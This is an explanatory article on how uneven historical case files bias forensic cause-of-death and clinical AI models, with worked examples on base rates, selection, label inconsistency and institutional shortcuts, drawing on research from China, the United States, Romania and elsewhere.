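# Historical case imbalance as a source of bias in forensic and clinical AI, and how to monitor for it

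## What is historical case imbalance, and which AI systems does it affect?

Historical case imbalance is a mismatch between the past case files an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from and the cases it later assesses. Some kinds of death, patient or district may be more or less common in the files than in those later cases, or different offices may have filled in the files by different standards. The problem arises in forensic medicine, where software has begun to draft opinions on why people died, and in clinical medicine, where software estimates who is ill or likely to become ill. Most of the files come from routine work rather than from representative sampling.

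In a hypothetical case, a 60-year-old farmer has died at home in a village in central China. Nobody witnessed the death, and his body has no injuries. His lungs are heavy with fluid, which fits both heart failure and poisoning by an organophosphate insecticide. The local examiner has no toxicology result yet and asks an AI model for a draft opinion. The model was trained mostly on files from large city institutes, where heart disease usually explains such findings in men of his age.

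*Poisoning deaths in China, 2006–2016* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reports 67,713 poisoning deaths in the national surveillance system over those eleven years. Rural residents made up 76% of the dead, and the rural death rate was 2.1 to 2.8 times the urban rate. Swallowing pesticide is still the most common method of suicide in the country, according to *Epidemiological analysis of pesticide poisoning cases in Zibo City, Shandong Province, China* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *FEAT* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts cause-of-death opinions for Chinese examiners and was trained on files from six forensic institutions.

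An opinion on the farmer's death has two parts, the cause and the manner. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Improving Cause-of-Death Reporting Glossary* defines the cause of death on a certificate as the sequence of medical conditions that did most to bring about the death. The manner of death is classified as natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. A guide from Clark County, Ohio, gives the example of a person who falls, develops pneumonia and dies of it. Pneumonia is the immediate cause, but the manner is accident because the fall began the sequence.

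Who decides the manner of death depends on the place. In the United States it may be a coroner or a medical examiner. A coroner is a county official who is often elected and need not be a doctor, while a medical examiner is an appointed physician, usually with training in forensic pathology. In China the police decide after considering the examiner's findings, according to *Retrospective analysis of 217 fatal intoxication autopsy cases from 2009 to 2021* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of a forensic centre in Wuhan.

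### How a model picks up the proportions of its files

Developers train a model on past files, each with a label, which is the answer that an examiner or doctor recorded in it. The training program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its outputs closer to the labels. As *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) explains, training reduces the average error over the available examples. In the basic version of the method, every file counts equally in that average, so a cause of death with a thousand files influences the model much more than a cause with ten.

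Suppose a hundred city files describe findings like the farmer's, with 95 labelled "heart disease" and five labelled "poisoning". If nothing else in the files separates the two groups, the model makes the fewest errors by returning heart disease every time, and is wrong in five cases out of a hundred. In a district where thirty such deaths in a hundred are poisonings, the same rule is wrong thirty times, each time by mistaking a poisoning for heart disease. The city and the district differ in their base rate, which is how common a condition is in a population before anyone examines the individual case.

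Strong evidence can outweigh a base rate. Once the laboratory finds a lethal level of insecticide in the farmer's blood, the number of city files that list heart disease hardly matters. The proportions matter most where the evidence is thin, so poorly equipped districts are a particular concern. Adding more files from the same institutes does not help, as Dockès and colleagues point out, because the bias is systematic and a larger sample only reproduces it.

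The same problem affects models that return probabilities. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so about 30% of the deaths to which it gives a 30% chance of poisoning should turn out to be poisonings. A model trained on the hundred city files would give the farmer a 5% chance of poisoning, which is right for the city but far too low for the village. An overall score can hide this error if most of the test cases are also urban. Evaluators therefore measure performance separately for each subgroup of cases, defined by place, cause, person or procedure.

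### Four kinds of imbalance

The phrase "historical case imbalance" covers four different problems. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) classifies mismatches between training data and real use by their cause, because the cause determines which remedies can work. The paper is about medical images, but most of its classification also applies to death files.

Some categories are rare, such as homicide by poison, which accounted for 14 of the Wuhan centre's 4,753 autopsies in thirteen years. In one case that Lin and colleagues describe, the suspect had put small amounts of the weedkiller paraquat on the victim's underclothes. The illness came on slowly, and by the late stage the poison was hard to detect in the body. No model will learn that pattern from a single file. The remedy is to pool examples from many institutes, or to have the software pass unfamiliar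 cases to a person. Developers often merge the rare categories instead, as Shen and colleagues did when they put infrequent causes and incomplete files under "Other".

Regional case mix, the proportions of different kinds of case in an office's work, is a separate fault because a cause of death can be common overall but nearly absent from one region's files. *Mortality from and Incidence of Pesticide Poisoning in South Korea* reports that between 2006 and 2010, intentional pesticide poisoning killed 11.25 people per 100,000 in rural areas, 5.25 in cities and 1.95 in the largest cities. Regional case mix is the easiest of the four faults to correct. Castro and colleagues note that if an epidemiological survey supplies the true local proportions, developers can reweight the training files or correct the model's probabilities afterwards. These corrections assume that a given cause of death looks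 the same in the training region and the region where the model is used.

Selection into the record determines which deaths or patients are examined at all. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiological analysis of 2,368 pesticide poisoning patients in Quzhou City, China*, warn that many Chinese patients abandon treatment and go home when their condition becomes hopeless. Hospitals lose track of them, so recorded deaths fall below the true number. Autopsy files are also selective. Suicides made up about 88% of the pesticide deaths in the national surveillance data of Wang and colleagues, but only 45 of the 72 in Wuhan (63%). The two datasets cover somewhat different periods, but the more likely explanation is that bodies reach a forensic centre when a death is suspicious or disputed.

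Selection is harder to correct than case mix because the files contain no record of the missing cases. Castro and colleagues show that if entry into the record depends only on the findings, the link between findings and answer is preserved. If entry depends on the findings and the answer together, the files can contain associations that do not exist in the population, and correcting them requires assumptions about how the selection worked. Case mix and selection are also easy to confuse. Nanjing, a city of several million, reported just 73 pesticide poisonings in ten years, 0.2% of the total in its province, according to *Epidemiological characteristics of pesticide poisoning in Jiangsu Province, China*. The low count could mean that poisoning is rare there or that cases are missing. Because 17 of the 73 patients (23%) died, against 5.5% across the province, Nanjing's milder cases may never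 have entered the register.

The last problem is with the labels. In the Chinese surveillance system, trained hospital staff oversee the data on deaths in hospital. For deaths elsewhere, village health workers or community hospital staff conduct a verbal autopsy, an interview with relatives or others about the symptoms and events before the death. Two deaths from the same insecticide can therefore enter the database on very different evidence. Reweighting the cases does not fix this. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution other than making strong assumptions or doing the tedious work of relabelling files to a common standard.

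Ordinary testing can also miss faulty labels. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) points out that even a model that makes no errors on its own biased dataset reproduces the bias. Jones and Glocker relabelled a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, trained models on medical images with these labels, and scored them against the correct ones. Accuracy did not fall significantly when a patient's group was hard to tell from the images, because the model applied what it had learned from the correctly labelled patients to everyone. When the group was easy to recognise, as sex and race are in chest X-rays, the model could learn a separate, wrong rule for the mislabelled group, and accuracy fell mainly for that group. Death files are probably more like the chest X-rays, since place names, house style and the range of tests show where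 a file comes from.

Fixing one fault can make another worse. Giving village files more weight corrects the case mix, but it also increases the effect of any errors in their labels. Training on equal numbers from each category helps with the rare categories, but Castro and colleagues caution that it creates a false case mix, which then needs correcting.

### The systems concerned

FEAT belongs to the newest group, which is built on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage. Several such models divide the work of reading the scene report, the autopsy findings and the toxicology, and a final one writes the conclusion. The system uses past files in two ways. The final model learned from earlier expert opinions, and the system also looks up similar opinions as examples to follow while it writes. *LAVA* (Chen, McCormick and colleagues, 2025) applied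 language models to a different kind of record, verbal autopsies, which are used where no doctor certifies the death. It used GPT-5 and several other methods to assign causes to 11,978 deaths of adults, children and newborns.

Other tools turn the wording of death certificates and investigators' reports into codes for statistics. The International Classification of Diseases has separate codes for pesticide poisoning by accident, suicide, homicide and undetermined intent, so a model that favours the most common intent in its training data moves deaths from one national total to another. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) describes a recent attempt to identify overdose deaths from investigators' reports.

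Image analysis in pathology covers wounds, tissue slides, post-mortem scans and the microscopic algae that help to diagnose drowning. In *The application of artificial intelligence in forensic pathology*, Orsini, Cioffi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 studies, many of them small. In one, researchers trained and tested a network on head scans from 25 people with fatal head injuries and 25 without. Fatal head injuries don't make up half of any mortuary's cases, so the study's accuracy of 70 to 92.5% is a poor guide to how many false alarms a mortuary would get. In *Autopsy Pathology's Paradigm Shift*, Miziara and Miziara (2026) still found mostly retrospective feasibility trials, with little testing across several centres.

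Clinical models, which estimate a patient's risk or suggest a diagnosis, face the same mismatch, which leads to wrong decisions about treatment. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports results for one model on images from three sources. Of the cases, 36 of 78 were malignant at Duke University, 27 of 103 at Emory University, and 447 of 449 in a set from the company iCAD. Probabilities that fit the Duke cases would tend to be too high at Emory, which could lead to needless biopsies, and too low on the iCAD cases, which could lead to missed cancers.

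### What is at stake in a death investigation

A medical examiner's opinion can decide whether there is a criminal case at all. If a model had classified the paraquat murder as natural lung disease and the examiner had agreed, the police might never have looked for a suspect. A wrong finding of homicide puts an innocent person under suspicion. Families also depend on the finding. Dalton (2026), in *Los Angeles medical examiner pushes for greater transparency in high-profile deaths*, reported that a court had sealed a 14-year-old girl's autopsy, so her parents waited months to learn that she had died of stab wounds. The county's chief medical examiner called the wait "unfathomable". The case did not involve software, but it suggests how much an answer matters to relatives, and a wrong answer may never be discovered.

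Errors in individual cases also accumulate in mortality statistics. Suicides fell up to 2018 as China banned the most toxic pesticides, and they fell more steeply in towns than in the countryside, according to *Impact of pesticide regulations on mortality from suicide by pesticide in China*. If a coding model misclassified rural pesticide deaths as heart disease, the rural problem would look smaller, and officials might conclude that the bans had succeeded there.

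### The proposal under examination

Shen and colleagues acknowledge the risk in one sentence among the limitations of FEAT. They write that potential biases from "historical case imbalances" call for continuous monitoring and human review of sensitive outputs, and they list "rigorous bias-detection pipelines" as future work. They do not specify what to monitor, for which subgroups, how large a gap should stop the system, or which outputs count as sensitive. A suspected homicide would surely count as sensitive, but the farmer's draft opinion reads "heart disease, natural", and nothing about it would prompt a reviewer to check it.

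## How do death investigation and health records become uneven?

A file on a death like the farmer's exists only because several people made decisions along the way. Someone reported the death, an official agreed to investigate it, and someone chose whether to pay for an autopsy and laboratory tests. A certifier then determined and recorded the cause and manner of death. Cases drop out at each step, and the remaining files contain more evidence in some places than in others.

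The fullest national figures come from the United States. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Medical Examiner and Coroner Offices, 2018* (2021) reports that offices learned of more than 1.3 million deaths in 2018 and accepted 605,000 for further investigation. About 2.85 million people a year were dying in the country at the time, so offices never learned of more than half of all deaths. The National Academies' *Strengthening the U.S. Medicolegal Death Investigation System* (2025), an expert review that concentrates on deaths in custody, reports that offices performed one full autopsy for every seven deaths referred to them. The 2018 census results were still the latest public ones when the National Academies wrote, and the Bureau planned to collect data for its next census between September 2024 and July 2025.

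### Deaths that raise no suspicion

Roth (2025) points out in *Cause of Death?* that most Americans who die get no investigation beyond what a treating doctor or funeral director notices. Older people and those with serious illnesses are especially unlikely to get more than a cursory look. That is reasonable when the illness did kill them, but it means a poisoning can pass as a natural death.

Romania leaves less to local choice, because a prosecutor must order an autopsy for every violent, suspected violent, sudden or otherwise unexplained death, and the forensic institute cannot refuse the case. In *Machine Learning Identifies High-Risk Suicide Profiles in a Population-Based Forensic Registry*, Piraianu, Culea-Florescu and colleagues (2026) studied the resulting files from two south-eastern counties with about 750,000 inhabitants. Of the 395 suicides they found between 2018 and 2024, 94.2%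 were hangings, compared with roughly half of suicides across Europe. There were 6.7 men for every woman.

Part of that pattern probably arises because a death reaches the prosecutor only if somebody at the scene finds it suspicious. If an elderly person with a known illness takes a fatal overdose, a doctor may certify the death as natural, and the prosecutor never hears of it. Piraianu and colleagues note that the victims in such cases are disproportionately women, so missing these cases raises the recorded shares of men and hangings. They therefore treat the sex ratio as an upper bound. Scene investigation may also be less thorough in the countryside, where 73% of the recorded victims lived, and this would hide the less obvious methods too.

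The paper still calls the registry exhaustive, although it is exhaustive only for deaths that prosecutors referred. The paper recommends comparing the registry with the civil death register for the same counties and years. This would reveal suicides certified outside the forensic system, but not overdoses that the civil register also lists as natural deaths.

### Who gets an autopsy

The American autopsy rate fell from 19.1% of deaths in 1972 to 7.4% in 2020, according to the College of American Pathologists' *CDC: Autopsy Rates Reached New Low in 2020*. The rate was 62.6% among people who died aged 15 to 24 and fell with age. People who died in hospitals, hospices and nursing homes were the least likely to be autopsied. *Forensic autopsies in Norway 1996–2017* (Ellingsen, Alfsen and Braut, 2021) reports a rate of about 4% of deaths, counting only autopsies ordered for legal or public-health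 reasons.

The manner of death makes a larger difference than age. The Washington Times (2023) reported that 98.7% of American homicides in 2020 led to an autopsy, compared with 49.3% of suicides and fewer than 1% of deaths from COVID-19. A collection of autopsy files therefore holds nearly every known homicide, about half the known suicides and very few of the natural deaths that account for most mortality. The homicide figure is partly circular, because a killing that nobody suspects and nobody autopsies is recorded as another kind of death.

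Distance and money also affect who gets an autopsy. Montana's medical examiner works from two sites, and the National Academies describe a coroner who drove a body for four and a half hours to reach one of them. Nebraska's only public autopsy facility is in Omaha. An office in the centre of the state closed in 2022, and another in the west closed in 2024. Each county pays for its own autopsies, including transport. When a Nebraskan dies alone and nobody finds the body for some time, there is no autopsy in 87% of cases. In Washington state, the pathologists under contract for the eastern counties all live west of the Cascade Mountains, and only one was willing to make the drive. Some coroners there waited several days for an autopsy or went without.

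An autopsy costs $4,000 to $8,000. The average office had a budget of $775,000 in 2018, and many rural offices have far less. One Alabama county of about 40,000 people spends 0.003% of its budget on death investigation, and an Alabama coroner told the National Academies that some of the state's counties have no cameras or body bags.

Cities have more resources, but their practices also change. Cook County, which includes Chicago, receives reports of about 16,000 deaths a year, examines 5,600 and performs autopsies on half of those, according to *A comparison of forensic anthropology casework*. Nationally, one in three accepted cases gets an autopsy. New York City has lost almost half its medical examiners since 2021, and those who remain no longer perform autopsies on suspected drug overdoses. A model trained on the city's older files would have learned about overdoses from full autopsies,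 but would now receive cases without them.

A shortage of forensic pathologists is behind much of this unevenness. The United States has about 800 working full time and needs at least twice as many, according to an estimate from a former president of their professional association. Over the past decade, an average of 37 have qualified each year, of whom about 21 stay in the field full time. Forensic pathologists also cluster in populous areas. In 2018, 78% served jurisdictions of at least 250,000 people.

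China has roughly 12,000 certified forensic pathologists for more than 1.4 billion people, according to Shen and colleagues. That is more than three times as many per head as in the United States, though the two counts may cover different kinds of work. The Chinese figure includes staff of police forces, prosecutors' offices and universities. Many of these pathologists exceed the recommended limit of 250 autopsies a year, beyond which accuracy declines. Shen and colleagues also report that poorly resourced areas are more prone to oversights and inconsistent conclusions. FEAT's files come from some of the country's leading institutions, so they probably show Chinese forensic work at its best.

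### Tests that nobody ordered

Toxicology creates a further gap because laboratories test selectively and a file may not show whether a test was negative or never done. In the Romanian registry, 76.5% of files had no blood-alcohol measurement and 68.1% had no entry for psychiatric history. Staff recorded these items only when they were positive, so a blank blood-alcohol field can mean that the person was sober or that nobody took a sample.

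The usual statistical fix, predicting missing values from recorded ones, fails here because every recorded value is positive. Piraianu and colleagues instead marked randomly chosen blanks as positive, in shares ranging from 5% to 50%, and repeated their analysis for each share. Their main findings held, but the results the missing tests would have given remain unknown.

American death certificates show a similar gap in how often they name specific drugs. In *Variable Classification of Drug-Intoxication Suicides across US States* and a later correction to its main table, Rockett, Hobbs and colleagues (2015) compared certificates from 2008 to 2010. Nationally, 75.1% of certificates for drug deaths named at least one specific drug. The share was 99.1% in New Hampshire and 68.7% in New Mexico, although both had a central state medical examiner. The figures predate much of the fentanyl epidemic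 and may have changed since, but archives that include those years still contain the vaguer certificates.

Thin evidence matters most for suicide by poison, where the examiner must judge what the person intended. *Method overtness, forensic autopsy, and the evidentiary suicide note* compared suicides in a federal database of violent deaths and found that people recorded as having poisoned themselves were more likely to have left a note than people who had shot themselves, even after adjusting for whether there had been an autopsy. Investigators probably want a note before they call a poisoning a suicide, whereas a gunshot or a hanging is easier to interpret. Poisoning suicides without a note then end up recorded as accidents or undetermined deaths, and a model trained on these records would learn to associate suicide by poison with a note.

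More autopsies might reduce such errors, and *Autopsy rates and the misclassification of suicide and accident deaths* offers some support for this. In its data from 1982 to 2022, higher autopsy rates tended to go with more recorded suicides and accidents, and with fewer deaths of undetermined or ill-defined cause. However, autopsy rates, suicides and accidents all fell over that period, so part of the correlation may be due to a shared trend.

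### Who decides, and by what standard

Coroners run most American death investigation offices but serve about a third of the population. The figures below come from the National Academies. An accredited office has passed an inspection by a professional body.

| Type of office, 2018 | Offices | Population served | Accredited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coroner | 1,630 | 34.3% | about 14% |
| City, county, district or regional medical examiner | 384 | 44.5% | about 29% |
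| State medical examiner | 22 | 21.2% | 52% |

Coroners and others who investigate or certify deaths have very different training. In Nebraska, the elected county attorney is also the coroner. In Alabama, funeral directors hold about 30% of coroner posts. In Texas, justices of the peace certify deaths and also hear traffic cases and landlord disputes. Only 16 states require any training for coroners and other death investigators (Rippy, 2023, *Let's Talk About Death*). Some coroners also get little practice, and 99 offices reported no cases in 2018. Job titles are an imperfect guide to competence, since a medical examiner in Wisconsin doesn't have to be a physician.

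Even well-equipped offices can classify the same kind of death differently. In 2008–2010, Maryland and New Hampshire both had central medical examiners, named the drug in about 99% of drug deaths, and had nearly the same overall rate of drug deaths, excluding homicides. But in the table from Rockett and colleagues, Maryland classified 9.9 of its 12.1 drug deaths per 100,000 people as undetermined, while New Hampshire classified 8.5 of its 11.5 as accidents. Differences in drug use are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The two offices seem to have had different conventions for deaths without clear evidence of intent, and a model trained on either state's files would learn the local convention as if it were a fact about the deaths.

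Information about the dead person's background can also influence the certifier. In ten years of Nevada death certificates for children under six, forensic pathologists were more likely to choose homicide over accident when the child was Black than when the child was white. The certificates alone cannot be used to separate bias from real differences in how the children died, so an accompanying experiment is stronger evidence. In it, 133 forensic pathologists judged a case with the same medical findings but one of two backgrounds. The child was either Black with the mother's boyfriend as caretaker, or white with a grandmother as caretaker. Homicide rulings were more common in the first version.

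Many forensic pathologists argued in print that the experiment could not demonstrate racial bias because it changed race and caretaker together, and that the caretaker's identity is a legitimate part of an investigation. The researchers replied that neither detail is medical evidence about the child's injuries, and that they meant to test the effect of such details in general. The critics are right that the experiment cannot isolate the effect of race. But it does show that background information changed the rulings, so the labels in real files may also depend on it.

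### Deaths in custody

Deaths in prisons and jails combine several of these problems, because the institution that held the person also controls much of the evidence. In 2009, Cayne Miceli, aged 43, died after staff at a New Orleans jail strapped her to a metal bed. Roth recounts that the pathologist saw needle marks on her arms and attributed her death to drugs before the laboratory results were ready. Her father arranged a second autopsy, which found that the marks came from medical treatment, that her blood contained no drugs or alcohol, and that she had died because staff tied her down flat during a severe asthma attack. Second autopsies are rare, and without this one her death would have stayed on record as caused by drugs.

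The man whose body was driven across Montana was 24 and had died in a tribal prison. The National Academies use his case to show how much evidence an examiner may need to classify a death correctly. The medical examiner found no obvious injury or disease, but microscopic traces in the kidneys pointed to a breakdown of muscle tissue, which restraint or certain psychiatric drugs can cause. Prison video showed the man sitting calmly in a restraint chair. An ambulance report established intent, because he had told the crew that he had swallowed four bottles of pills in a first attempt at suicide. Without the video and the ambulance report, the same autopsy findings could easily have led to a different ruling on the manner of death. The examiner estimated that one case in 20 or 30 needs this much work.

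### What survives on paper

A finding can become training data only if somebody stores it in a usable form. In 2018 about 43% of American death investigation offices had a computerised case-management system, and a quarter had no internet access apart from staff members' own devices. An earlier survey, cited in *A Census of Medicolegal Death Investigation in the United States*, found in 2017 that 31% of responding offices kept their records entirely by hand. Offices that serve more than 250,000 people are better equipped. Developers who want many digital files will therefore tend to get them from large urban offices, which also employ most of the pathologists.

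Death certificates cover far more deaths, nearly all of them, but contain less detail. The certifier lists a chain of medical conditions, and Roth objects that this format is poorly suited to deaths with several interacting causes and omits social circumstances. The federal government publishes a standard certificate but cannot require states to adopt it, which is one reason coding is inconsistent between states.

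### Estimating the deaths that the record missed

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a rare chance to measure this kind of error. Hospitals tested nearly all their patients for the virus, while people who died at home often had no test. In a *Science Advances* study, Mathew Kiang of Stanford University, Andrew Stokes of Boston University and their colleagues treated the causes recorded for hospital deaths as reliable labels and used them to assess deaths elsewhere, according to Boston University's *New Estimates of Uncounted COVID-19 Deaths Reveal Critical Gaps*.

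Scientific American's *COVID probably killed 150,000 more people in its first two years* describes a study of about 5.7 million records of deaths among adults aged 25 and over between March 2020 and December 2021. The researchers trained a model on the death certificates of people who had died in hospital, so that it learned which combinations of details went with a recorded COVID-19 death. They then applied it to natural deaths outside hospital and compared its predictions with the official causes.

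CIDRAP's *Early official COVID death tolls may have undercounted by 19%* reports a model estimate of 995,787 deaths from COVID-19, 19% more than the official 840,251. Of the roughly 155,500 estimated uncounted deaths, 111,245 happened at home, where the estimate was 160% above the official count. Many of the death certificates listed Alzheimer's disease, heart disease or diabetes instead. The estimate exceeded the official count by 31% for Hispanic people, 15% for white people, and 34% in the poorest fifth of counties.

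Alabama had the largest gap of any state, at 67%, followed by Oklahoma at 51% and South Carolina at 47%. The study did not examine the reasons, but Alabama's poorly funded elected coroners are an obvious possible explanation. Some coroners also said that families had pressed them to leave COVID-19 off the death certificate, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Over 150,000 COVID-19 deaths went uncounted early in pandemic, study finds*. *Excess natural-cause deaths in California by cause and setting* had suggested that states with a central medical examiner might miss fewer deaths because they can do more postmortem testing. Oklahoma has a central medical examiner and still had the second-largest gap, so the type of system cannot be the whole explanation.

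The study's main weakness is its assumption that a COVID-19 death at home resembles one in hospital after adjusting for the details on the certificate. People who die at home may differ in ways that no certificate records, such as how quickly they fell ill or whether they avoided doctors. The study's range for its total, 990,313 to 1,001,363, is too narrow to allow for much error of that kind. In the study's favour, the predicted uncounted deaths peaked in the same months as the official ones, and the total is close to a separate federal estimate of just under a million excess deaths. These checks support the national figure more than the figure for any one state or group.

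Boston University suggests that the method could be adapted to drug overdoses, deaths in police custody and deaths from extreme heat. Each would need a large set of cases, like the hospital deaths, in which nearly everyone had the relevant test. For overdoses, offices that run toxicology tests in every case might supply one. For custody deaths, it is hard to see where such a set would come from, because the doubtful evidence originates in the institution that held the person.

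### Where clinical training data come from

Clinical records are selective in a similar way, since a hospital has data only on the people who reach it and the tests its doctors order. Psychiatric histories were missing in Romania partly because people who had little contact with health services left few records for the forensic institute to find.

Developers then draw on a small number of hospitals. In 2020 Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz examined where American researchers had found patients for image-based diagnostic models. Among studies whose patients they could locate, 71% used at least one group from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 of the 50 states supplied no patients. Their study covers papers from 2015 to 2019, so it describes tools developed before language models entered clinical work. The concentration probably arose because large university hospitals in those three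 states had digital image archives and staff to label them, just as large urban offices have the usable death files.

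## How does an uneven record change what a model says?

### The base rate

The city-trained model gave the farmer too low a chance of poisoning because it had learned a city's base rate. Suppose findings like his are five times as likely after pesticide poisoning as after other causes of death. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with a base rate, is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. The rule multiplies the prior odds, those before anyone examines the body, by five.

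In a city where pesticide causes 2% of such deaths, the findings raise the prior odds from 2:98 to 10:98, a probability of about 9%. In a village district where pesticide causes 10%, they raise the prior odds from 10:90 to 50:90, or about 36%. The same findings should therefore lead to very different answers in the two places.

Anyone who knows both base rates can convert the city answer into the village answer without retraining the model:

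> new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

Here the village's prior odds are about 5.44 times the city's, so the model's old odds of 0.102 become 0.556, which is again 36%. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) derive the same rule for clinical risk scores in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. They note that developers often train these scores on a more balanced mix of sick and healthy patients than doctors will see. If the disease is rare in practice, the uncorrected probabilities are then too high.

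The error matters when it changes a decision. If an office orders toxicology whenever the chance of poisoning exceeds 20%, it would not test the farmer based on the city model's 9%, but it would based on the corrected 36%. If the findings were a thousand times as likely with poisoning as without it, the city model would give 95% and the corrected figure would be 99%, so the office would order the test either way.

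A wrong base rate also guarantees a minimum number of mistakes. If a model flags 5% of patients and 20% have the condition, at least 15% of its answers must be wrong. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, measured the gap between predicted and actual rates for intensive-care patients in the United States. In every ethnic group they examined, accuracy was lower where the gap was wider. Part of that correlation follows from the arithmetic above, but the gaps were evidently large enough to affect accuracy.

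Like the case-mix corrections mentioned earlier, the conversion rule assumes that each cause of death produces the same findings in both places. Statisticians call this assumption label shift. It is often a reasonable starting point because diseases cause symptoms. *Verbal Autopsy Methods with Multiple Causes of Death* (2008) applies that reasoning to interviews with relatives. Hospital deaths have a different mix of causes from deaths in the wider population, so the mix of symptoms differs too.

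Even so, several widely used verbal autopsy programs, including InterVA and Tariff, treat the probability of each cause of death given the symptoms as the same everywhere. Li, Wu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Bayesian Nested Latent Class Models for Cause-of-Death Assignment using Verbal Autopsies* that this assumption is almost always wrong.

Label shift can also be too simple an assumption. In a collection of verbal autopsies from six study sites, where researchers knew the true causes of death, relatives' answers differed strongly between sites even for deaths from the same cause. Two examples are the answers about trouble breathing and drinking alcohol. Drinking habits may differ between the sites, and so may families' willingness to admit to them.

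*Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices* (2023) reports a similar problem with InSilicoVA, another program of this kind, after checking its results against causes of death determined from tissue samples of newborns. The program's error rates for prematurity did not differ strongly between countries, but its ability to recognise deaths from complications during birth varied, notably in Mozambique and Sierra Leone.

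The farmer's case could go wrong in the same way. If bodies from remote villages reach the examiner late and decomposition hides some signs of poisoning, his findings might be only twice as likely after poisoning as after other deaths, rather than five times. The correct probability for the village would then be 18%, but the conversion rule would still give 36%. The rule also needs the model's original probabilities to be well calibrated, and Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) point out in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that modern neural networks' probabilities are not.

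### Too few examples

A correct base rate is little help if the model has seen too few local cases to learn what they look like. Suppose a solvent smell from the stomach accompanies 60% of deaths from a certain insecticide. Among ten files, the smell could easily appear in four or eight, so a model might learn a rate of 40% or 80%. Among a thousand files, the rate will nearly always lie between 57% and 63%. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of files, so a hundred times as many files make it ten times smaller. A model estimates many such quantities at once, and in a small group some features will by chance seem to predict the cause of death.

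Files from other places can partly make up for the shortage. City files can teach a model how a diseased heart looks, which is probably much the same in a village, but only village files can teach it what is peculiar to village cases. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, express this as a scaling law, a formula for how error falls as data grow:

> error in a group ≈ A ÷ (examples from that group)^p + B ÷ (all examples)^q + C

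A is large when the group differs from the rest in ways a model can learn only from that group's examples. B is large when examples from any group help. C is the error that remains however much data a developer collects, for instance because the findings are ambiguous. The exponents p and q determine how quickly the error falls as examples are added.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets. In one, a model had to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. For patients aged 55 and over, only images from their own age group helped, and p was about 0.2. At that rate, halving the error takes 32 times as many images. The fitted curve implies that the model would wrongly rank a benign lesion above a malignant one in about 13% of pairs with 200 images from older patients, and in about 7% with 4,000. For younger patients, images from both age groups helped.

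The formula also implies that a small group should have more than its natural share of the files, even if the aim is only to reduce errors across the whole population, because the first examples from a group reduce its error much more than later ones do. If rural deaths are a tenth of all deaths, A is the same for rural and urban deaths, and p is 0.5, rural files should make up about 19% of the training set. Rolf and colleagues warn against taking their fitted values too literally, since different values can fit the same data about equally well.

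More recent experiments show that adding examples of a group does not always improve a model's performance on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained partly trained models on datasets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. For chest X-rays, a model did equally well on older patients whether or not the additional training included any. For skin images, a model was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source if the additional training included none of them.

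The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit. Patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the initial training images, yet extra images of them brought no improvement. Alloula and colleagues propose that the benefit depends on how differently the model represents the groups internally. If it represents two groups similarly, examples of one can substitute for examples of the other. They proved a version of this for additional training that changes only the model's last layer, and found the expected correlation in experiments on images and text.

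For death investigation, this suggests that a shortage of rural files matters most if rural files differ from the others in the features the model uses. They may well differ, since they tend to contain less evidence. A shortage of files on one age group might do no harm if age hardly changes the signs of a given cause of death.

Adding data from another source can make a model less accurate for some groups. Tan and colleagues trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. At one of the 12 hospitals studied, adding data from any other hospital improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but almost always reduced it for patients whose ethnicity was listed as "Other". Increasing a group's share of the training data did not reliably improve results for that group. The training sets were fairly small, so much larger ones might still help, but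 the results show why a developer has to test accuracy for each group after adding data.

### Signs of the institution

Different institutions often see different kinds of case, so a model can rely on signs of where a file comes from instead of signs of disease. Researchers call this a shortcut. Suppose a city institute contributes 1,000 files to a training set, including 20 poisonings. A county institute that receives only suspicious deaths contributes 100 files, including 30 poisonings. The two institutes use different report templates. A model could estimate the probability of poisoning from the template alone, returning 2% for city files and 30% for county files, and be perfectly calibrated on new files from both.

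The template is useful evidence as long as each institute keeps receiving the same kinds of case. It becomes misleading if a village office adopts the city's template, because the model then estimates a 2% probability of poisoning for a farmer who was poisoned. The same happens if the county institute starts accepting every unexplained death, because the model still estimates 30% from its template. A test on held-back files from the original institutes would reveal neither problem, because the template still predicts the kind of case in those files.

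Medical images contain many clues of this sort. Wang and Odabachian (2026) warn in *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* that differences in tissue processing, equipment and institutional practice can introduce batch effects, which are systematic differences between laboratories unrelated to disease. Objects in the picture can also serve as shortcuts. Rolf and colleagues left out skin images with patches on them before training. A model could rely on a patch, even though it is not a feature of the lesion, if patches appeared mostly beside lesions of one type.

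Examiners often order toxicology tests because they already suspect poison, so a model trained on death files can learn to associate a completed toxicology section with poisoning, regardless of the results. The Romanian registry described earlier is an extreme case, because staff recorded blood alcohol only when it was positive. A model that relies on such signs reproduces the investigators' suspicions. It performs worst on poisonings that nobody suspected, where a second opinion would be most useful.

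### Causes that nobody recorded

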